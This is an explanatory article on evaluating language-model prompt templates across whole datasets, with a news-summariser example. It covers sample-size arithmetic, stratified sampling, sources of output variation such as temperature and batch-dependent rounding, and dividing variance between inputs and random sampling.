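# Evaluating prompts across whole datasets of inputs when language-model outputs vary

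## What evaluating a prompt on a dataset means

A prompt is an instruction that a person writes in ordinary language for a large language model, a program that generates text. Some prompts are used only once, but others are templates, in which a developer fixes the wording and leaves a slot for software to fill with a new item each time, such as a customer's email or a news article. Evaluating a template means finding out how good its outputs are across all the items it has to handle, and usually also whether another wording would do better.

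A news summariser, for example, takes one article at a time and returns one summary, and its prompt has to work on a collection of 1,000 articles. The prompt is the fixed instruction, each article is an input, and each summary is an output. If the model runs again on the same article with the same prompt and settings, the new summary is called a repeat. The scenario comes from *Towards Dataset-scale and Feature-oriented Evaluation of Text Summarization* (Lee, Bahukhandi and colleagues, 2024), which uses "dataset scale" to describe judging a prompt on a large test set instead of a few instances.

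People commonly test a prompt on only a few instances. Lee and colleagues interviewed six users of language models, from language-technology researchers to environmental scientists, and asked how they would refine a summarisation prompt that had to generalise to 100 articles. All six described roughly the same routine of writing a first prompt, skimming the responses and revising. They would pick a few examples at random, and all six agreed that skimming becomes infeasible with hundreds of summaries. A person can judge whether a single summary is acceptable by reading it, but with 1,000 articles most summaries will go unread, so evaluation must also rely on measurements and averages. Reading five summaries may still reveal a fault that nobody had thought to measure, but it gives little indication of how common that fault is.

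A model can also produce different summaries of the same article. For each prompt and input, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each summary is one draw from it. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that with only one output per prompt, nobody can distinguish the prompt's effect from random variation between draws.

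### The target quantity and its estimate

Suppose the news team cares about length. Let *f(x, y)* be a measurement on output *y* for input *x*, here the number of words in the summary. The quantity the team wants to know about a prompt *p* is

$$\mu(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p,\,x)}\big[f(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For one article, average *f* over all the summaries the model might generate, weighted by their probability. Then average the result over all articles. Nobody can compute this directly, because the possible summaries are far too many, so the team estimates it from *N* articles with *K* outputs each:

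$$\hat{\mu}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_i, y_{ik})$$

Research on automatic prompt optimisation, where software searches for better wordings, uses much the same quantity. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, define a prompt's value as its expected reward over inputs and estimate it by the average over a validation set. They call this average a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one computed from random samples, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of test episodes. Their notation leaves the random draw of the output implicit. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, includes it explicitly by writing each score as a function of both the question and a random seed.

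With three articles and two outputs each, the calculation fits in a small table. The word counts are invented.

| Article | First output | Repeat | Mean for the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| Election report | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| Football match | 48 | 60 | 54 |
| **Estimate** | | | **70** |

The estimate is 70 words. If the editors want summaries of 50 to 80 words, three of the six summaries miss the range even though the average falls within it. If *f* instead equals 1 when a summary is within the range and 0 when it is not, the same formula gives the share of summaries with acceptable lengths, here 50%. Most questions about a prompt's typical behaviour, and many about its failures, can be put in this form once someone has chosen the measurement.

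The team also has to decide which articles the outer average covers. The 1,000 articles are the whole population if the summariser will only ever process those, but they are a sample if they also stand for next month's news. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two cases. ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, summarises benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance across a broader population of similar questions. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test with published questions, where only the fixed set matters. For most prompts the broader population matters too, because people write them for inputs that do not exist yet.

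An estimate from a sample needs a measure of its likely error, such as the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated average and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computes it by averaging the repeats for each question, taking the standard deviation of those question means, and dividing by the square root of the number of questions. In the table, the article means of 66, 90 and 54 have a standard deviation of about 18.3, so the standard error is 18.3/√3, or about 10.6 words. With the same spread and 1,000 articles, it would be about 0.6 words. Treating the six summaries as independent observations would give about 7.1 words, which is too small because two summaries of the same article tend to resemble each other. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which for these three articles is roughly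 49 to 91 words. This interval only illustrates the arithmetic, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Tasks with a right answer and tasks without one

For some tasks the choice of *f* is easy. If a prompt asks a model to solve an arithmetic problem or name the company an article is about, each input has a correct answer. *f* is then 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and its average is the prompt's accuracy. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026), another work on prompt optimisation, defines a prompt's score as the average, over a dataset, of a function that compares the model's output with the known answer.

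Summaries have no such key. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, showed people summaries of 100 CNN articles from three systems and asked which they would want to see while browsing the web. Three people judged each article. By majority vote, summaries from GPT-3, an OpenAI model, were best for 58% of the articles, against 36% for BRIO, a model trained specifically on pairs of articles and summaries. But the judges unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and more than 60% of the articles had at least one vote for BRIO. Goyal and colleagues conclude that there is no universal definition of a good summary.

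Part of the disagreement comes from readers needing different things. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, give the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may want the methods and statistics, while a family doctor may want the clinical implications and contraindications. A summary that serves one well can be nearly useless to the other, and a single score doesn't show this difference.

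Two kinds of metric are available for such tasks. A quality metric is meant to measure how good an output is, so a higher value is always better. A feature metric measures one characteristic of an output, such as its length, complexity or tone, and the desired value depends on the goal. Lee and colleagues, who built the visual tool Awesum around feature metrics, give the example of complexity, which should be lower in a summary for children than in one for professionals. A set of features can also make a vague aim more specific. For example, an "academic" summary might be one that is complex, very formal and neutral in sentiment.

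The boundary is not perfectly clear. Lee and colleagues count faithfulness to the source article as a feature, though few if any news editors would want less of it. A feature metric also can't settle whether a prompt is good. If the summaries average 70 words, someone still has to decide whether that length is right for these readers. But the number's meaning is fairly clear, and when the number is wrong, it gives some indication of what to change in the prompt.

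### Why word-overlap scores fall short

The best-known quality metric for summaries is ROUGE, which dates from 2004. It compares a generated summary with a reference summary written by a person. It counts the single words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) that the two share, or measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order (ROUGE-L). It takes little compute, and its results are reproducible. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found it in 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed. A news team with 1,000 new articles would first need 1,000 human-written summaries, which is a serious obstacle.

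Two good summaries of the same article may have few words in common. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives the example of a factually correct summary that scores lower than another only because it uses synonyms. When Casola and colleagues scored human summaries against other people's summaries of the same documents, the average ROUGE-L was only about 25 to 29 out of 100 on three datasets. Swapping one human reference for another also changed which summarisation systems scored highest.

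For fluent modern output, ROUGE can rank systems in the wrong order. On 500 CNN articles from a standard test set, Goyal and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 24.7 for GPT-3 and 31.4 for BRIO, but their human judges had preferred GPT-3's summaries on newer CNN articles. BRIO had learned to imitate the style of the reference summaries, which raises ROUGE scores.

Newer tests mostly agree. Cachola and colleagues asked a model to expand reference summaries into longer prose without adding information, and ROUGE scores fell. They also asked 20 volunteers to choose between summaries written for their own queries. The ROUGE variants' agreement with the volunteers was only 0.03 to 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but ROUGE was at a disadvantage because the titles of the retrieved papers were used in place of a proper reference summary. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared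 14 automatic metrics with human ratings on seven datasets and found that ROUGE-L did moderately well on one set of news summaries, with a correlation of 0.55. Those summaries came mostly from systems of 2017 to 2019, which varied considerably in quality. Summaries produced by the same strong model from two wordings of a prompt will usually differ much less, and in ways that a count of shared words is unlikely to detect.

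### What a difference between two prompts can come from

Suppose the news team writes a second prompt, runs it on the same three articles with two outputs each, and gets an average of 64 words instead of 70. The difference could come from the inputs, the random draw, or the prompt. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same worry among researchers interviewed about their work with language models. When they revise a prompt, they cannot easily tell a meaningful change in the outputs from noise.

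The random draw could easily explain the difference between the two prompts. Under the first prompt, two summaries of the football match were 48 and 60 words long, a gap twice as large as that difference. Running the first prompt again might well give an average of 64 too. This variation between repeats is sampling noise, which Wang calls prediction noise and Haase and colleagues call within-model variance.

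The choice of articles can mislead even when the model's answers never vary. Wang imagines two fully deterministic models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The number of correct answers would typically shift by about five if someone drew another 100 questions of the same kind, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better. Similarly, the first wording of the prompt might have done better on three other articles, perhaps because the second one shortens election reports and lengthens everything else. This uncertainty from the choice of inputs is input noise, which Wang calls data noise.

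The team wants to know the prompt effect, μ(p₂) − μ(p₁), which is the difference it would find if it could run both prompts on every article and average over every summary the model might generate. The six-word difference between the two averages is an estimate of this effect, but the averages alone don't show how good the estimate is.

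## Why a handful of test inputs misleads

Many people judge a prompt from less evidence than the six summaries in the news team's table. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise design prompts. Reif and colleagues cite the study for its finding that users routinely "over-generalized from single data points". Some users stopped revising as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once, and others gave up a promising prompt after one failure.

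It is easy to be wrong when keeping or dropping a prompt based on one article. A prompt that fails on half of all articles will still summarize the first one well half the time. A prompt that succeeds on 80% of articles will fail on the first one in five times, and a team that then drops it loses a fairly good prompt. Bowman (2023) makes a similar point about models in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. One success is weak evidence that a model can do a task in general, especially if someone picked the example for a demonstration, and one failure is weak evidence that it can't, because the model will often succeed once the request is reworded.

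### How people test prompts

Experienced developers often test in much this way. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers who had built software around prompts. Thirteen tested by reading outputs, nine ran automated tests, and some did both. One developer, who had built a summariser for voice memos, talked to a phone for about ten minutes and checked whether the summary made sense. Another tried a prompt by hand on three or four examples, then ran it on 50 to 100 cases once a proper evaluation setup existed. A third said that a prompt had seemed really good but was "just terrible" on a completely different set of inputs.

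Later studies find that informal testing is still common. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from February to May 2025 with 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", unstructured trials judged by intuition. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers, 82% of whom had "vibe-tested" a model, most often on tasks from their own work. The survey is about comparing models rather than prompts, and its volunteers, who responded through social media, are probably keener testers than most users.

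The 13 researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed, ten of them PhD students, were more wary of single outputs. They often generated five to ten outputs to see the range. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT, looking for rare behaviour. But these are mostly repeated outputs from one prompt. Ten summaries of the same article show how much the model's wording varies, but very little about how well the prompt will work on other articles.

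Lee and colleagues sort the problems with current practice into five types, which they took from earlier studies and heard again in their own interviews. Evaluation is *opportunistic* because people test whatever inputs they see first or find easy to judge. It is *manual* because someone has to read the outputs. It is *multi-criteria* because a summary can be accurate but too long, and *dynamic* because people change their criteria when they notice unexpected flaws. It is often *unactionable* because a team can know that the summaries are poor without knowing which instruction to change.

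A larger test set helps with only some of these problems, and it gives the editors more to read. If they start to care about tone halfway through, they will judge the second prompt's summaries by a different standard from the first's, however many summaries there are. Van der Maden and colleagues also found teams that had collected plenty of evaluation data but could not fix their product, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search component that supplied documents, or the model itself. More inputs do reduce the error that comes from chance, and the size of that error is easy to calculate.

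### What a few passes can show

Suppose that the editors mark each summary as a pass or a failure, that they pick articles at random, and that the model writes one summary per article. If a prompt fails at a rate *f*, the probability that *n* summaries in a row all pass is

$$(1-f)^n$$

A prompt that fails on 20% of inputs has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five inputs in a five-input test. The table gives the probability of seeing no failures for several failure rates and test sizes.

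| True failure rate | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A prompt that fails on 45% of articles would still pass all five test inputs about one time in twenty, so a clean result on five inputs can't rule out failure rates below 45% at the usual 95% level. With 20 inputs the limit is 14%, and with 100 it is about 3%. For a large number of inputs *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, or about 0.3% for 1,000 articles.

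If a prompt fails on one of five test inputs, the observed failure rate is 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. The prompt might be nearly perfect or might fail most of the time. Twenty failures in 100 inputs give the same observed rate, with a narrower interval of about 13% to 29%.

Comparing two prompts takes even more data. Suppose one prompt succeeds on 80% of inputs and another on 70%, and the team tests each on its own 10 randomly chosen articles. The worse prompt scores higher about 22% of the time and ties about 18% of the time, so the better prompt does not score higher in roughly 40% of such tests. With 50 articles each, this happens about 15% of the time, with 100 about 6%, and with 200 about 1%. Testing both prompts on the same articles usually reduces the error, but ten articles are rarely enough to detect a difference of ten percentage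 points.

### When a larger set is still the wrong set

These calculations all assume that the editors choose articles at random. Suppose instead that they test only short articles because those are quick to check. Suppose also that 40% of the articles are short, and that the prompt fails on 5% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. A test on 300 short articles will give an estimate near 5%, with a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. Testing more short articles will narrow the interval around 5%, still far below the overall rate of 20%.

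*Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat* (Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2023) describes a team's entry in a 2023 competition to score chatbot replies automatically. The team often developed a promising prompt on a few examples, then found that it broke on conversations from a different chatbot. The model would treat part of the conversation as its instruction and write the next line of chat instead of a score. To choose between prompts and settings, the team labelled 156 conversation turns by hand, assuming that they resembled the final test data, but most of that data came from two collections that the 156 turns did not cover. The team thinks this mismatch most likely made its choices worse. Newer models would probably keep to the requested format more often, but choosing a prompt on the wrong data is a problem with any model.

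Itzhak and colleagues show how much the choice of inputs can matter, even with a fairly large set. They took 200 coding problems from two standard benchmarks and had language models playing a beginner compare the answers of two OpenAI models. One model won only 3% of the comparisons on the original problems, but 77% after software rewrote the problems to suit a beginner. It won 6% when the software reworded the problems without tailoring them to a beginner, so rewording alone did not cause the change. Real beginners might have chosen differently from the simulated ones. Still, a team building a tool for beginners could have tested thousands of problems like the originals and picked the wrong model.

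Developers know about this problem but get little help with it. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 50 developers to rate questions that come up when they change a prompt. "How representative are the examples?" was among the highest rated. In 90% of ratings, developers considered the question frequent, and in 90% they said a tool that answered it would be helpful. One developer warned that without diverse test data the result is "a prompt that's really good on the inputs you have". None of the 72 research and commercial tools in the study addressed this question.

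### Random and stratified samples

The easiest remedy is a simple random sample, in which every article has the same chance of selection. The team can number the 1,000 articles and let a program draw 100, so nobody's sense of which articles are typical or easy to read affects the choice. Random selection also justifies the error calculations above. The sample can still contain too many football reports by chance.

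Stratified sampling prevents that particular accident. The team divides the articles into categories, called strata, and draws a random sample within each one. It then combines the category averages according to how common each category is:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{strat}} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{f}_h$$

Here *W_h* is the share of all articles in category *h*, and *f̄_h* is the average measurement in the sample from that category. If the sample has the same category proportions as the collection, this equals the ordinary average.

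Stratified sampling adds more precision when the categories differ more. As an invented example, suppose 30% of articles are court reports with summaries averaging 66 words, 30% are election reports averaging 90, and 40% are football reports averaging 54. The standard deviation is 10 words within each category but about 18 across all articles, so a simple random sample of 100 gives a standard error of 1.8 words. A stratified sample of 100 in the right proportions gives 1.0, because differences between the categories no longer add to the error. A simple random sample would need about 325 articles to match that.

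Stratifying usually helps less when outputs are scored pass or fail. If a prompt fails on 10% of one half of the articles and 30% of the other half, stratifying a sample of 100 only reduces the standard error from 4.0 to 3.9 percentage points. It also guarantees that both halves appear in the test, which may be the better reason to do it.

Six of the 20 developers in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* did something close to this, sorting inputs into categories and picking examples from each. This is stratified sampling only if the examples are picked at random within each category and the average is weighted by each category's true share. Without that weighting, taking five examples from every category gives a rare kind of article as much influence as a common one. If the articles have no category labels, software can group them by similarity.

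Choosing what to sample from is often the harder problem. If the prompt must also handle next month's news, a random sample from a quiet August may contain no election reports. Some developers tried to fill such gaps by asking colleagues to attack the prompt, generating extra examples with a model, or collecting complaints from users. Even so, three of the 20 found that their prompts did worse with culturally diverse audiences after release. The model can also change, and *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineers, notes that a prompt that once produced a useful output may fail on another model version. A stored test set helps because the team can rerun it after every update.

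### Rare inputs with costly failures

A random sample is a poor way to check rare inputs. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 articles cover criminal trials, where a summary that reports an accusation as a conviction could get the publisher sued. A random sample of 100 articles will contain two of them on average, and none about 12% of the time. The team should therefore test the trial reports separately.

Say it tests all 20 trial reports and a random 80 of the other 980 articles. The prompt fails on 8 of the 20 and on 4 of the 80. Simply pooling the results gives 12 failures in 100, or 12%, which is much too high for the collection as a whole, since trial reports are 20% of the test but only 2% of the articles. Weighting each group by its true share gives

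$$0.02 \times 40\% + 0.98 \times 5\% = 5.7\%$$

The 5.7% is the right estimate of how often a summary fails overall, but an editor who saw only that number would miss the 40% failure rate on trial reports, so both need reporting. The 40% is an uncertain guide to future trial reports because it comes from 8 failures in 20, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 19% to 64%. Even the lower end would probably be unacceptable for this kind of article.

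If the team can roughly estimate how much harm each kind of failure does, it can average harm instead. If a failure on a trial report does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one, trial reports account for about 89% of the expected harm, despite being 2% of the articles. The weight of 50 is a judgement about harm, and the team should keep it separate from the weights that correct for how it drew the sample, because mixing them would produce a number that measures neither the failure rate nor the expected harm.

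### What small tests are good for

Small tests quickly find gross failures. A prompt that fails on half of its inputs has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a test of five inputs (see the table above). If a summariser answers in the wrong language or copies out whole articles, the team will normally find out within a few minutes, so generating 1,000 summaries first would be wasteful.

Reading a few outputs can also show what a larger test should measure. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues, who worked on summaries for law enforcement, used informal checks to work out what to look for, then generated many more responses with different prompts and settings and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and that researchers should support them rather than replace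 them. Several of Reif's interviewees also found informal reading more productive early on than formalising a benchmark. *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories* (2025), which covers research that uses models to analyse collections of code, also places small pilot tests between the first prompt and the full run.

For this purpose the articles don't need to be random. The team will probably learn more from a very long article, a live blog with no single story and a report that corrects an earlier one than from three ordinary match reports. If the prompt fails on the live blog, the editors can start fixing it straight away. But the pass rate on these articles isn't a sound estimate for all 1,000, because the editors chose them for being difficult.

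## Why the same prompt gives different outputs

If the news team runs the same prompt on the same articles twice, it will normally get two different sets of summaries. Most of this variation comes from a random draw that developers deliberately build into text generation. Rounding errors and changes on the provider's servers also contribute, and can alter a summary even when the team turns the random draw off.

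### From scores to a random draw

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt, the article and the summary so far. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the process starts again for the next token. The usual conversion is

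$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z_i* is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose a summary so far reads "The court", and only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The top token therefore has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between the scores.

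| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruled | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| said | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| found | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The formula can't divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

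Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before the draw. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Claude models do this with "top-p sampling", which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "ruled" and "said" would together reach 91%, so the system would remove "found" and the other two would rise to 73% and 27%.

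Small chances of a different token add up over a whole summary. Suppose a 75-word summary takes about 100 tokens, and the top token has a 95% probability at each step. The chance of drawing the top token every time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and two runs would match word for word at most about once in 20,000 pairs. Many of the differences will be trivial, but an early one can determine whether the summary opens with the verdict or with the background to the case, and later tokens depend on that opening.

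### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

The same prompt and article often give different summaries even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums.

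Researchers disagree about why the order changes between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to graphics processors (GPUs), which run many calculations in parallel and may not finish them in the same order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this is mostly not the cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same result. It attributes the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the scores for one article can depend on how many other people are using the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit it too, because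 they varied the batch size and the hardware.

A rounding error matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once one token changes, the model computes every later score from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the standard calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The replacements made generation slower, and in a separate speed test, 1,000 short outputs took 42 seconds instead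 of 26.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With so few problems, a single answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. For two models that don't write long chains of thought, it was below two points even on the 30 problems.

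These figures are for BF16, a common number format with few digits. With the more precise FP32 format, the variation almost disappeared. The reasoning model produced differing texts for over 90% of the 500 problems in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. But according to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, which makes it impractical for many services.

Outputs with different text can still give the same measurement. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, and found that 49% to 100% of greedy outputs changed, depending on the model and task. On one set of programming problems, only 26.2% of a model's programs were identical in both formats, but 97.6% had the same pass or fail result. Similarly, two summaries with different wording may well be almost the same length.

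People who use a model through a provider's service usually can't choose the number format or the batch size. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested how well four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, find faulty lines in computer programs, with 13 runs per model at temperature 0. Between 42% and 87% of cases produced at least two different sets of lines, depending on the model and the set of programs. Some newer models don't offer temperature 0. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature.

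### Changes behind a fixed model name

The system that runs a model can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay fixed for each model name. But it can update the surrounding software, including the part that draws tokens, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

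Faults in this software can have larger effects. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 to three overlapping bugs. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration at certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users reported, and the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

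A product built on a model can change even when the model doesn't. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes in March and April 2026 affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but not the model's weights or the API. A developer who tries a prompt in a chat app or coding tool is therefore also testing the product's own instructions and settings.

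If the news team runs its first prompt on Monday and its second on Friday, it may mistake the effect of a server change for the effect of the second prompt. Alternating between the two prompts within one session makes this mistake much less likely. The team should also rerun the old prompt whenever it tests a new one, instead of comparing the new results with a stored score from last month.

### What temperature 0 hides

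The model's uncertainty remains even where temperature 0 gives the same summary every time. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that greedy decoding produces a single output even when the probabilities are widely spread, which hides the variation that sampling would show. In the court example, greedy decoding always picks "ruled", although the model gives the other two words a combined probability of one third. If readers will get summaries generated at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 can miss faults that occur in a third of them.

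Changing the temperature can also change the average score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to work on a programming task over many steps. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. It is safest to test a prompt at the temperature it will have in use.

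Temperature 0 doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise either. *GYROval* (2026) reports Miller's warning that it may only turn one kind of variance into another, or bias the result. In one example, a model's probability of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. With one answer per question at temperature 1, the variance of the scores is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the random draw. Averaging many repeats removes nearly all of the 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly where that probability is above one half and incorrectly where it is below. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions, so repeats can't reduce it. In another example, where the right answer is the more probable one on most questions, temperature 0 biases accuracy upwards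 from 2/3 to 3/4, because the model always gives its more probable answer.

Outputs can also be very stable across repeated runs and still depend on the wording of the prompt. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models the same table of gene statistics and ran each prompt ten times. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave nearly identical outputs. Riasat then compared the lists produced by two similar wordings of a request for the top 20 genes, dividing the number of genes in both lists by the number in either. The overlap was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3. For two lists of 20, 0.74 means 17 genes in common and 0.08 means three.

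The gap is too large to be random variation between repeats, so it must come from the wording. But Riasat notes that one prompt put slightly more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so Gemini 3 may have followed a real difference in the instructions. The comparison also used only one table, which is like testing two summary prompts on a single article. Stable outputs can also be wrong. In another of Riasat's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

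### Running the same test twice

The news team can measure noise by running one prompt twice on the same articles with nothing changed. This is often called an A/A test, because both sides of the comparison are the same. In the small table of word counts for the first prompt, the first outputs average about 68 words and the repeats about 72, a difference of more than three words without any change to the prompt.

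Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points from single runs may therefore be noise.

*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) reports a similar result from a company's own test on a simpler task. The firm, Verne, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ten times on the same 150 maths problems at temperature 0.7, and the scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. In 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least three points, so a team that treated a three-point drop as a real decline would often have raised a false alarm. A paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem, flagged none of the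 45 pairs.

At temperature 0, Verne's scores varied by only 0.67 points over five runs, which is one problem out of 150. For the coding agents, temperature 0 did not reduce the variation, probably because an agent produces a very long sequence of tokens, with many near-ties where a rounding error can change its course. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of tokens. A short news summary has far fewer near-ties, so temperature 0 would probably help more there.

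Some tests are less noisy than this. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, ran each model three times per benchmark and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The largest standard deviation, 4.2 points, was on a benchmark with only 100 questions.

Averages can also hide many changes in individual results, because gains and losses partly cancel out. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI web developers, the same model made two sets of first attempts at 980 tasks, at temperature 0 and under the same conditions. 11.5% of the tasks passed in one set and failed in the other, and the pass rate for one project fell from 30% to zero.

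## How much of the variation is due to the prompt

The six summaries in the news team's small table range from 48 to 95 words, although the model wrote them all under the same prompt. Part of that spread comes from the articles and part from random sampling. Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because variances from independent sources add up. The team can therefore divide the total variance into shares and, once it has tested several prompts, calculate the prompt's share.

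### The law of total variance

For a single prompt, the total variance equals the variance of the per-article averages plus the average variance between repeats of the same article. In symbols,

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x,y)] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_y[f(x,y)\mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\operatorname{Var}_y[f(x,y)\mid x]\big)$$

This is the law of total variance, which Wang uses to separate input noise from sampling noise. In the small table, the article averages of 66, 90 and 54 words lie 4, 20 and 16 words from the overall mean of 70, and the squares of those distances average 224. The individual summaries lie 4, 5 and 6 words from their own article's average, and those squares average 25.7. These two averages add up to 249.7, the variance of all six word counts. So about 90% of the variance comes from differences between articles and 10% from the random draw.

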